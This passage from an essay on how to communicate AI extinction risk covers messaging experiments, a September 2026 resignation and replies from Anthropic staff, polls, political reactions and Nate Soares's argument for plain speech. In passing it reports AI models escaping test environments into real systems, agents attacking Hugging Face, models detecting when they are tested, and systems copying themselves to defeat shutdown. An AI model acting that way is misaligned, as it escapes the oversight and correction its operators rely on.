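Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about present harms will lead to laws that also reduce the risk of extinction. Their comparison is with environmentalism, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually came together in one political agenda. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise suggests that everyday worries could be a "gateway" to existential risk. Nobody has tested this step in the experiments described here, and it depends heavily on which laws people demand:

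| Policy | Present problem it could address | Would it help against a misaligned superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining and unemployment benefits | Lost jobs | No |
| Age limits on chatbots | Harm to children | No |
| Independent testing before release | Unsafe products | Yes, if the tests look for dangerous abilities and the system can't hide them |
| Mandatory reporting of incidents | Hacking and other accidents | Partly, by giving early warning |
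| A way to shut AI down in a crisis | Cyberattacks | Only if the system can't copy itself or disable the switch |

Parents angry about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide might get a law that requires independent testing, which could later help catch a more dangerous system. They might equally be satisfied with an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that campaigners would have to deliberately connect each present harm to broader rules. That means bringing up the larger danger at some point, at least with politicians.

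In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for education and redistribution as well as for constraints on technology companies. Money for schools and lower taxes on wages might help workers, but they would do nothing to prevent an AI from escaping. A campaign about jobs could therefore achieve all its goals without reducing the risk of extinction. A campaigner who privately cares most about extinction would also have to decide whether talking only about jobs is honest.

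### Future lives and present lives

None of these experiments compared a warning about people who might live in the future with an otherwise identical warning about people alive today. The extinction messages differed from the others in subject, tone or length, so the results can't show whether the moral argument behind a warning matters. Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that extinction messages are unpopular is no evidence against longtermism in particular. It would be equally a problem for someone who followed Alexander's advice and said only that AI might kill the listener.

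The closest evidence comes from Schubert and colleagues, who found that more people considered extinction uniquely bad when reminded that humanity could have a long future. They did not ask whether people wanted a law or trusted the person who gave the reminder. In the trust experiments, people disliked leaders who would sacrifice some lives to save more, but being willing to make that sacrifice is different from mentioning future generations.

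Researchers could cheaply test whether emphasizing future generations changes how people respond to AI risk. They could give two groups the same article about misaligned AI, changing only one paragraph to describe either the eight billion people now alive or the far larger number who might live later. A third group could read about something unrelated. All three groups could then answer questions about the risk, the policy and the writer's trustworthiness, be offered a real petition to sign, and answer the same questions again two months later.

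## The warnings of September 2026 and how the public received them

Researchers usually test warnings about AI on survey participants. In September 2026, a few warnings posted by employees of AI companies reached millions of people outside any study, and pollsters began asking about the danger within days.

### The resignation and the reply

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

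Coxon's argument was narrower than those phrases suggest, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake. Researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and he didn't think private companies should make that decision alone. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners".

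Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, soon replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other safety researchers at the company backed Coxon, according to Lichtenberg. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation, because former employees of AI companies had made such claims before.

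Readers could easily combine the two posts into a claim that neither man made, that there was a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030. Coxon named a date about four years away but gave no probability, and "could" covers anything from a remote chance to a likely one. Hubinger gave a probability, but it covered ten years and was his own estimate rather than the company's.

Both spoke in plain words about the death of people now alive, so readers didn't need to care about distant generations to be alarmed.

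### Why this warning spread

Other employees had resigned with similar warnings. Lichtenberg and Newton give these figures for how often people viewed the posts:

| Post | Date | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike leaves OpenAI, where safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic, warning that "the world is in peril" | February 2026 | About 1 million in two days |
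| Coxon leaves Anthropic | September 2026 | 159 million |
| Hubinger agrees with Coxon | September 2026 | 41 million |

Plain language can't fully explain the attention Coxon's warning got. Leike's complaint sounds like an office dispute, but Sharma's warning was as blunt as Coxon's and got less than a hundredth of the views. Hubinger had been posting such warnings for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that an AI that thought it could kill us "just murders us", and few people outside the field noticed.

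The audience had changed by September. Lichtenberg points out that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, there was no public backlash against AI for his warning to build on. In February and March 2026, three polling organisations found that opinion on data centers had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. That summer, PBS reported, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. Someone who had already heard about these accidents, and disliked the companies anyway, had less reason to dismiss Coxon as a crank.

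Part of the explanation may be luck. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a claim that seems more plausible each time people come across it, whatever the evidence. He also describes an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy others instead of relying on their own judgement. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a warning is as likely to be true as false, and anyone who looks into it reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time. Two people look into it and publicly call it true. A third looks into it and privately concludes that it is false. Taking all three opinions together, the chance that the warning is true is:

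(0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.144 ÷ 0.24 = 60 percent

In a cascade, the third person should side with the first two, and so should everyone after them. A million people could therefore agree because of two opinions. Cascades spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the 159 million views are not evidence of whether Coxon was right.

### The chief executives and Congress

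On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay in which he weighed AI's cures against the need for caution. He called the agents that attacked Hugging Face a "fanatically devoted collective" and worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that the pace should be slower. Like Anthropic, Altman promised to admit outside evaluators. ABC News' *Divisions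 emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Amodei's proposal was milder than Coxon's language might have suggested. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and Altman also expected rapid progress to continue. There were also strong reasons to keep racing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition with China, the pursuit of profit and the record-breaking share sales that Anthropic and OpenAI had been planning. OpenAI said it would not go public that year while it worked on safety.

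Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go much further. Early in September they announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would forbid companies to develop superintelligence, temporarily pause advanced AI development, and direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Newton thought it unclear whether the bill had much chance of passing Congress. Some Republicans were also concerned. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. In November Amodei was still offering Congress "an early outline" of a possible law.

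### What the president said

On 13 September, reporters at Donald Trump's golf course in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or face more regulation. According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, he answered that "very negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He did say "We could put guardrails", but he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins".

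If the warnings are right, that last remark doesn't answer them, because a country doesn't win by being the first to build something it can't control. Eight days later he said that "robots" would not be attacking people any time soon, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026). That doesn't answer the warnings either, because Coxon had written about systems that could hack anything and acquire power and resources, which they could do without robots.

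Trump also changed the vocabulary. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reported that American government documents would now call all AI "super intelligence". By 9 October Trump was calling anyone who said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, although Stanciuc (2026), in *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*, explained that the president's order binds only government agencies. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, objected to a similar phrase of Trump's, "superior intelligence", because it places AI above the people who are supposed to govern it. The new name also creates a more practical problem for campaigners, who use "superintelligence" for something that nobody has built yet. A listener who has picked up Trump's usage might think that a ban on superintelligence would abolish chatbots.

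Trump's position later softened a little and then hardened again. In mid-October he accepted that AI needs some oversight, according to Коммерсантъ's *Трамп согласился с необходимостью «присмотра» за ИИ* (2026). On 9 November the Russian state news agency РИА Новости reported his view that the risks were exaggerated and controllable, in *Трамп заявил, что риски ИИ преувеличены и их можно контролировать* (2026). The two statements are compatible if he thinks ordinary supervision is enough.

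His administration did more than these remarks suggest. In August it had set up a voluntary security review for advanced models before their release. Amodei credited the White House with a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents, and wrote that its Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. These measures fall far short of the ban that Sanders and Casar wanted.

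### What the polls found

Four American polls came out within about a month of the resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described a poll by the research firm Public First for the news organisation POLITICO. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* presented another. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported on a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC. The fourth was Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

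| Poll | Date and sample | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults online | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity |
| CBS News | Published 18 September | Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and wanted to slow development but not stop it |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults online and by telephone | 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly |
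| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September, adults nationwide | 73% were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival |

The POLITICO figure combines 17 percent who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20 percent who called the risk significant and 26 percent who called it moderate. Quinnipiac's 73 percent combines 38 percent who were very concerned and 35 percent who were somewhat concerned. A headline that gives only the total therefore doesn't distinguish people who expect humanity to be destroyed from people who are only somewhat concerned.

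The results also don't show how many people accept the argument about misaligned AI. A terrorist who used AI to design a plague might threaten human survival too, and someone worried about that could truthfully tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned. After several weeks of news about escaped AI agents, Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, and 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity while 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. The difference matters for policy because keeping powerful AI in trustworthy hands might satisfy people who mainly fear terrorists, but it would not satisfy people who fear misaligned AI.

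Support for a pause depended on which alternatives a poll offered. POLITICO asked people to choose between pausing AI, because it was already "good enough", and continuing for the sake of its benefits, and they preferred the pause by 48 to 31 percent. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted to slow down. Given the option, some of those who chose POLITICO's pause would probably have chosen a slowdown, which is closer to Amodei's proposal than to the Sanders bill.

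Party loyalty made less difference than one might expect after the president's dismissal. In the POLITICO poll, 60 percent of those who had voted for Trump in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, as did 70 percent of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. The parties were further apart on the speed of development, but AP-NORC found that majorities of both, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, thought it too fast.

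### Whether opinion had changed

It would be natural to conclude that the September warnings had frightened the country. To check this, one has to know what people thought before, and most earlier polls asked something else. Two polls from 2023, which the Center for AI Safety and the research group Rethink Priorities used to make quite different points, show how much the wording matters:

| Date | What people said | Share of Americans |
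|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI threatens humanity's future | 61% |
| 2023 | AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | 22% |
| September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | They are concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

Comparing either 2023 result with the 63 percent from 2026 does not show whether public fear changed. The question that produced 22 percent in 2023 asked what was likely and set a deadline, whereas the 2026 questions asked what could happen at any time. A comparison of 22 with 63 percent would suggest that fear had almost tripled in three years, while using the other 2023 result, 61 percent, would suggest almost no change. The two 2023 results are 39 points apart, far more than any change a pollster could expect to find between 2023 and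 2026.

Asking the same question twice avoids this problem, as long as the samples are similar. Even then, small changes mean little. POLITICO's poll has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points, and the margin for the difference between two such polls is larger:

√(2.2² + 2.2²) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

If a later poll found 65 percent instead of 63, this could easily be chance.

In September, Quinnipiac repeated one question from March. It found that 53 percent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34 percent expected more good than harm. Quinnipiac described this as "little changed" from the end of March, although the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay had all happened in between. This result is the best evidence here against a sudden change in public mood. But a person can expect AI to be useful in daily life and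 still fear that it will cause human extinction, so the question might have missed an increase in that fear.

The largest measured change in public opinion was about data centers, and it came earlier and had nothing to do with Coxon. The September polls may also have measured worry at its peak. POLITICO's poll began the day after Amodei's essay appeared, and in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, the effect of a short political statement disappeared within two months. Pollsters could test this by repeating POLITICO's question when AI is less in the news.

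### Concern, priorities and action

Polls about AI tend to measure concern rather than salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, because anyone answering such a poll is already thinking about AI. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About as many said the same about protecting American workers, and many said it about promoting innovation. Respondents could call all of these important because they didn't have to choose among them. When Coleman and colleagues had Americans rank eight issues, preventing human extinction from any cause, not just AI, came sixth.

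Opponents of AI had succeeded mostly in fights over data centers. Lichtenberg cites a count showing that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Over the summer the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. In polls by Gallup and by The Economist and YouGov, at least 71 percent of respondents opposed a local data center, more than opposed a nuclear plant.

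These opponents had good reason to act and an easy way to do it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77 percent of respondents worried that electricity rates would rise, and a council or governor can refuse permission for a data center. People worried about superintelligence can't resolve their concern through a local council, and stopping one laboratory would leave the others at work. Blocking data centers might slow AI down a little, but a company can build somewhere else, which would satisfy neighbours who object to the noise.

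The extinction warnings drew enormous attention but much less visible action. The 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence has 134,015 signatures, about one for every 1,200 views of Coxon's post. The comparison is rough, because a view may last only a second and his readers may not have been shown the statement. The most notable collective action came from inside the industry. In July, after the escape from OpenAI's test, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" development.

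The November midterms were a poor test of how much voters cared. Labow reports that shortly beforehand 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, while 39 percent said neither party could do a good job. Only 31 percent approved of how Trump was handling it. Voters worried about extinction had allies in Sanders and Hawley, but no obvious party to choose. Members of Congress can see from the polls that most voters want safety rules, but not that anyone will lose a seat for failing to pass them.

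### Whether the warnings are a sales pitch

Coxon anticipated one objection in his post, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. AI companies need investors to believe that they own the most powerful technology in history, and warning that it could end history makes it sound that powerful. Serazio joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your emails. He also noted that the alarm of 2023 came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

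This argument is better than the charge of lying because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. That also makes it hard to test, since every warning from the industry, even a true one, would count as advertising. The investment after 2023 is weak evidence for it, because ChatGPT had just shown investors a product that people wanted. Serazio's own research is evidence against it. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, so advertisers apparently don't think that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI.

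Investors might see it differently from customers, but they also have to consider what governments will do. Newton put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. If a warning raised the chance of a ban that made the company worthless by five percentage points, the expected loss would be:

0.05 × $965 billion ≈ $48 billion

To be profitable, the warning would have to raise the company's value by more than that. A mild law, however, could favor large companies, because they can afford evaluators and audits more easily than small competitors can. It is therefore reasonable to look closely at which rules the large companies ask for.

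The public was less cynical than many commentators. In POLITICO's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned that AI could kill humanity truly believed it, while 26 percent thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Even so, 74 percent of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. Someone who thinks Amodei means what he says may trust him less for it, since he is still building the technology he warns about.

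The experiments on readers give little support to the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. But the September debate was mostly about evaluators and the speed of progress, neither of which would address a present concern like electricity bills.

### Whether the warnings are false

Philip Ball thinks extinction by AI is simply not going to happen, and Trump said the same with less explanation. One reason to agree is that people heard similar warnings in the spring of 2023 and are still here. How much this should count depends on what the warnings predicted. Suppose someone in March 2023 put the chance of extinction at 10 percent over the following ten years, the same each year. The chance of surviving the first three and a half years would have been:

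0.9^(3.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.96

Survival was very likely even if the estimate was right, so having survived is almost no evidence for or against it. The evidence is even weaker if the danger grows as AI improves, because most of the danger would then lie ahead. But anyone who was nearly certain in 2023 that everyone would be dead by now was wrong.

If humanity is alive and well in 2036, Hubinger can point out that he only said "more than 10 percent", which allowed for a large chance of survival. Events will rarely prove such an estimate wrong, so people have to judge it by the reasons behind it. Coxon and Hubinger mostly left out their reasons, as one has to in a short post.

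### Why they keep building

Many people's first reaction to Hubinger was to ask why he still went to work. Stanciuc described the companies' situation as a trap in which everyone believes in the danger and nobody can stop it alone. For example, if two equally careful companies both race, the chance of catastrophe might be 10 percent. If one stops, the other carries on a little more slowly and the chance falls to 9 percent, but the company that stopped loses its business and influence. If both stop, the chance is 1 percent. Each company would therefore like both to stop, which explains why the executives asked for coordination and for governments to help make it legal and binding.

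Amodei gave a more hopeful answer in November. He believes Anthropic makes everyone else safer through a "Race to the Top". When it adopts a responsible practice, he says, talented people choose to work there because of it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if Anthropic stopped, which gives him another reason to continue.

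He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic therefore reduces the danger only if its example does more good than its competition does harm, and nobody outside the company has the figures to check this. His strongest evidence is that rivals copied practices from Anthropic, but this doesn't show how much faster they moved because Anthropic was competing with them.

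Every company can tell itself that its rivals are less careful, but at most one can be right. Coxon told Axios that there was perhaps "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" at Anthropic, and that it could help people justify pushing ahead. The excuse is more tempting when it is hard to check, and researchers at one laboratory seldom know what their competitors are doing about safety. Staying isn't necessarily dishonest, because a researcher who thinks the race will go on regardless can reasonably decide to work on alignment, as Hubinger has.

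### What makes an insider credible

People who profit from AI also know the most about it, so listeners who ignore everyone with a financial interest will miss the best-informed sources. But if they believe all of these sources, they can be misled by claims that serve the speakers' interests.

A warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interests. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Hubinger stayed, but he said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for its most important problem shortly before it hoped to sell shares to the public. He had said much the same in 2022, when there was far less money to be made from it. Coxon's admission that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety also adds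 to his credibility, because someone trying only to damage the company would have left it out.

All of this is evidence that they were sincere, but they could still be mistaken, and agreement among colleagues is weaker support than it looks. Newton, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, observed that the company's sense of doom attracts talent. If people join because they already fear AI, the fact that several of them fear it is weak evidence that the fear is justified. Concern from researchers who joined without it and changed their minds because of something they saw would be stronger evidence.

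Claims that outsiders can check are better still. Coxon said that models can now detect when someone is testing them, and other researchers can investigate that claim. The attack on Hugging Face was persuasive evidence partly because Hugging Face had reported it before OpenAI came forward. METR, an independent research group, later investigated the attack, and Anthropic hired METR to investigate escapes by its own models.

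The embedded evaluators are supposed to do this all the time, with offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily could presumably make them leave, which is one reason he wants governments to require them. The public seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Someone who doesn't trust Anthropic might well believe an evaluator's report about it, as long as Anthropic can't end the evaluator's work over an unwelcome finding.

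## Saying everything one believes or tailoring the message

People who think AI could kill everyone disagree about how much of this to tell the public. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that anyone who fears extinction should say so "loudly and often", even if they work in AI policy.

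### Soares's argument

The post consists largely of anecdotes and advice, but the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Many people who fear extinction talk about a milder danger instead, because they expect listeners to accept it more easily.
2. Listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief, and they take the belief less seriously.
3. Listeners also become suspicious when a speaker fears something terrible but asks for very little.
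4. Listeners respond well when people state the real fear plainly.
5. People who fear extinction should therefore say so.

Soares reminds speakers that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies share their worry, so speakers needn't present it as a fringe opinion. He uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, which a speaker can do politely. They can tell a senator that he doesn't have to agree, and work with him on other things in the meantime. Speakers also don't need to be certain of disaster. Soares thinks some get so caught up in whether the chance is 25 or 90 percent that they sound unsure of everything, even though they are quite sure the companies are being reckless.

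He also criticises people who think the danger is substantial but argue that even a tiny chance would justify action. One reader had pointed out that the public hears this argument about all sorts of things and has learned to ignore it.

Soares's example of asking for too little is SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He thought it seemed "fishy" to ask for annual reports if you believed everyone was going to die, and he had advised its authors to be much more explicit about extinction. Legislators weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it.

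Suspicion of tailored messages can go too far. In reply to Soares, one reader argued that nobody will believe a warning about children unless the speaker also calls the people building AI evil. Others have said that anyone who really believed the warnings would turn to violence. But people often ask for less than they want because they think the smaller request is achievable. Someone who wants to end most carbon emissions can sincerely support a subsidy for solar panels.

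### What the evidence shows

At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggested that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map" was a much bigger worry, and that this could start in as little as three years. The guests had underestimated what the official was ready to hear.

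Soares also cites the advance praise for the book as evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Several well-known people they reached through distant acquaintances, including the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well.

Soares acknowledged that few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and that most elected officials and people working in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it publicly. Even if he had picked the seven security professionals at random, five out of seven would be consistent with anywhere from about 29 to 96 percent of the profession feeling the same way. More importantly, nobody received a milder book for comparison, so the praise can't show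 that bluntness helped.

The defeat of SB 1047 doesn't settle the question either. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a new industry because it contained too little about extinction. He admitted that they had both interpreted the result to fit what they already believed.

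The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris raised further objections in the LessWrong comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thought a stronger bill would have been even less likely to pass, and asked who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Soares recalled expecting a blunter bill to do worse in the legislature but more good in public debate, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight. Shlegeris also thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already been receptive in summer 2023.

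Shlegeris agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but warned against treating a belief as obvious when the audience has never considered it. Listeners may then wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots. This is the problem of inferential distance again, and speaking with more conviction can make it worse. Soares answered that he didn't want anyone to pretend something was obvious.

### When a date passes

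Plain speakers often get asked when the disaster will happen. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a speaker understands AI. The speaker says there is a 90 percent chance of extinction by 2030. The listener takes this as the real chance if the speaker understands AI, and assumes it is 10 percent otherwise. If everyone is still alive after 2030, the chance that the speaker understood AI falls to:

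(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10 percent

If the speaker had said 30 percent, it would fall only to 44 percent:

(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 44 percent

A dated prediction of extinction can only hurt the speaker's credibility, because anyone alive to check it will find that it failed. It is safer to predict something that people can live to see, such as AI systems doing most AI research by a certain year. Soares's advice doesn't require a date, but speakers who expect disaster within three years can't leave that out and still claim to be saying everything they believe.

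Public attention can also fade without any failed prediction. One of Soares's readers recalled Greta Thunberg's furious 2019 speech about climate change and doubted it would have the same effect now.

### The case for starting closer to home

Soares wrote mostly about conversations with officials and other influential people, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when voters don't care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials usually decide it. On this view, a campaigner should begin with whatever people already care about.

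An organiser at PauseAI tried something similar. The idea was that people who joined for any reason would eventually worry about extinction, much as some people become vegan for the environment and later care about animals. The organisers of Artists Against Generative AI, a Facebook group with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. After about a year, the organiser decided that every campaign should put extinction first. This is one person's experience, and the artists may have wanted a campaign about art, but it shows that people with a present grievance won't necessarily join a movement about something else.

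Tailoring can also mean giving different reasons to different audiences, such as patriotism to conservatives and fairness to liberals. Research on climate change gives little support for doing so. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans. Six significantly shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on both parties. A well-known earlier study, *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, had recast environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. When Voit and colleagues repeated it in 2026, the recast appeals didn't bring conservatives and liberals closer together. If the same is true of AI, campaigners lose very little by giving everyone the same reasons.

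Others doubt that there should be a popular campaign at all. Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, opposed the growing effort to organise voters to pressure politicians. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* explains that people in AI safety had mostly worked behind the scenes. It also describes a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. A mass movement has much less control over who joins and what they say than a small group of policy experts does.

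### Do extremists help moderates?

A radical flank is a group whose beliefs, demands or tactics are more extreme than those of the rest of its movement. It might make the moderates look reasonable by comparison, or make the whole movement look dangerous. If a radical flank helps the moderates, Soares and the moderates could both benefit from carrying on as they are.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested this on 2,772 people. In their climate experiment, participants first read about an invented group that wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over 15 years, or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. The group either held peaceful marches or damaged property and threw stones at the cars of oil company employees. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group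 and rated their support for it out of 100:

| What the first group wanted | Support for the moderates if the first group marched peacefully | Support for the moderates if the first group used violence |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-out over 15 years | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| End to fossil fuels within a year | 70.2 | 72.8 |

When one group used violent tactics, the moderates became more popular by about four points on average. The group's extreme demand did not significantly change the moderates' popularity. An experiment on animal rights had similar results. In both experiments, people liked the first group less if it had extreme demands or tactics.

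Simpson and colleagues acknowledged that the conditions favoured the moderates. Participants read about the two groups one after the other, which made the contrast obvious, and no opponent claimed that the groups were the same.

Other results are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes an experiment in which 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for climate policies. Moderate activists gained no support as a result. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six American experiments in which extreme protests made movements less popular, and in five of them support for the cause also fell.

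The effect varies with the case. Dasch and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found that violent activists made moderates more popular in a British dispute about university catering. In an American dispute about fracking, the contrast mainly hurt the violent group. Chamberlain and Madsen, in a 2025 review summarised in the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, found effects in both directions and thought harm to the moderates more likely when violence was involved.

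Real protests have produced equally mixed results. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites polls in which British support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4 percent before a wave of Just Stop Oil protests in 2022 to 53.7 percent afterwards. The fund supports climate activism, so it had a reason to choose a favourable result. WWTF (2026), a Viennese research fund, describes a study by Mayrhofer and colleagues of two years of German news. When coverage of Last Generation, whose members are known for gluing themselves to roads, increased, support for the moderate Fridays for Future rose in readers' comments at left-leaning outlets and fell at right-leaning ones.

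The clearest lesson for AI is that violence is a poor strategy as well as wrong. It usually hurts the people who use it, and moderates can't count on gaining from it. But most of this research is about tactics, and the best-known radicals in the AI debate are radical in their demands. Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a worldwide ban, by airstrikes if necessary, but he opposes private violence. In the experiments by Simpson and colleagues, extreme demands alone didn't increase support for moderates. So there is little reason to assume that calls for a ban will win support for groups that only want safety tests.

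The contrast may also be weaker for AI than for these causes. People already know what a car or a slaughterhouse is, so they can understand the problem while disagreeing with an activist's solution, but many have never heard the argument that AI could be misaligned. If one speaker puts the chance of extinction at 95 percent and another at 10, they might conclude that the second is more sensible, or that neither really knows.

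### Four things a speaker might do

Speakers who want to be honest still have to choose what to say. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 10 percent chance that superintelligence will kill everyone this century. She loves her children, but as a longtermist she works on AI mainly because extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. At a school meeting she tells other parents only about the danger to their children.

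If Maria starts with the children and mentions future generations later, she is choosing which true reason to give first, which is ordinary courtesy. A doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking can begin with heart disease even if the doctor worries more about cancer. Alexander's and Herd's advice to begin with the listener's own lifetime is also mostly about which true reason to give first.

Maria goes further and leaves out future generations altogether. Whether this misleads the parents depends on what she wants them to support. If she wants independent safety tests, the danger to their children is reason enough, and concern for future generations would only strengthen the case. But suppose she wants to ban superintelligence for 200 years, and believes that a safe one would cure most diseases. Waiting 200 years matters little if humanity lasts for millions of years, but no child at the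 school would live to see the cures. Parents who care only about their children might prefer a much shorter delay. Maria would then be asking them to support a policy whose justification depends on a reason she hasn't given them.

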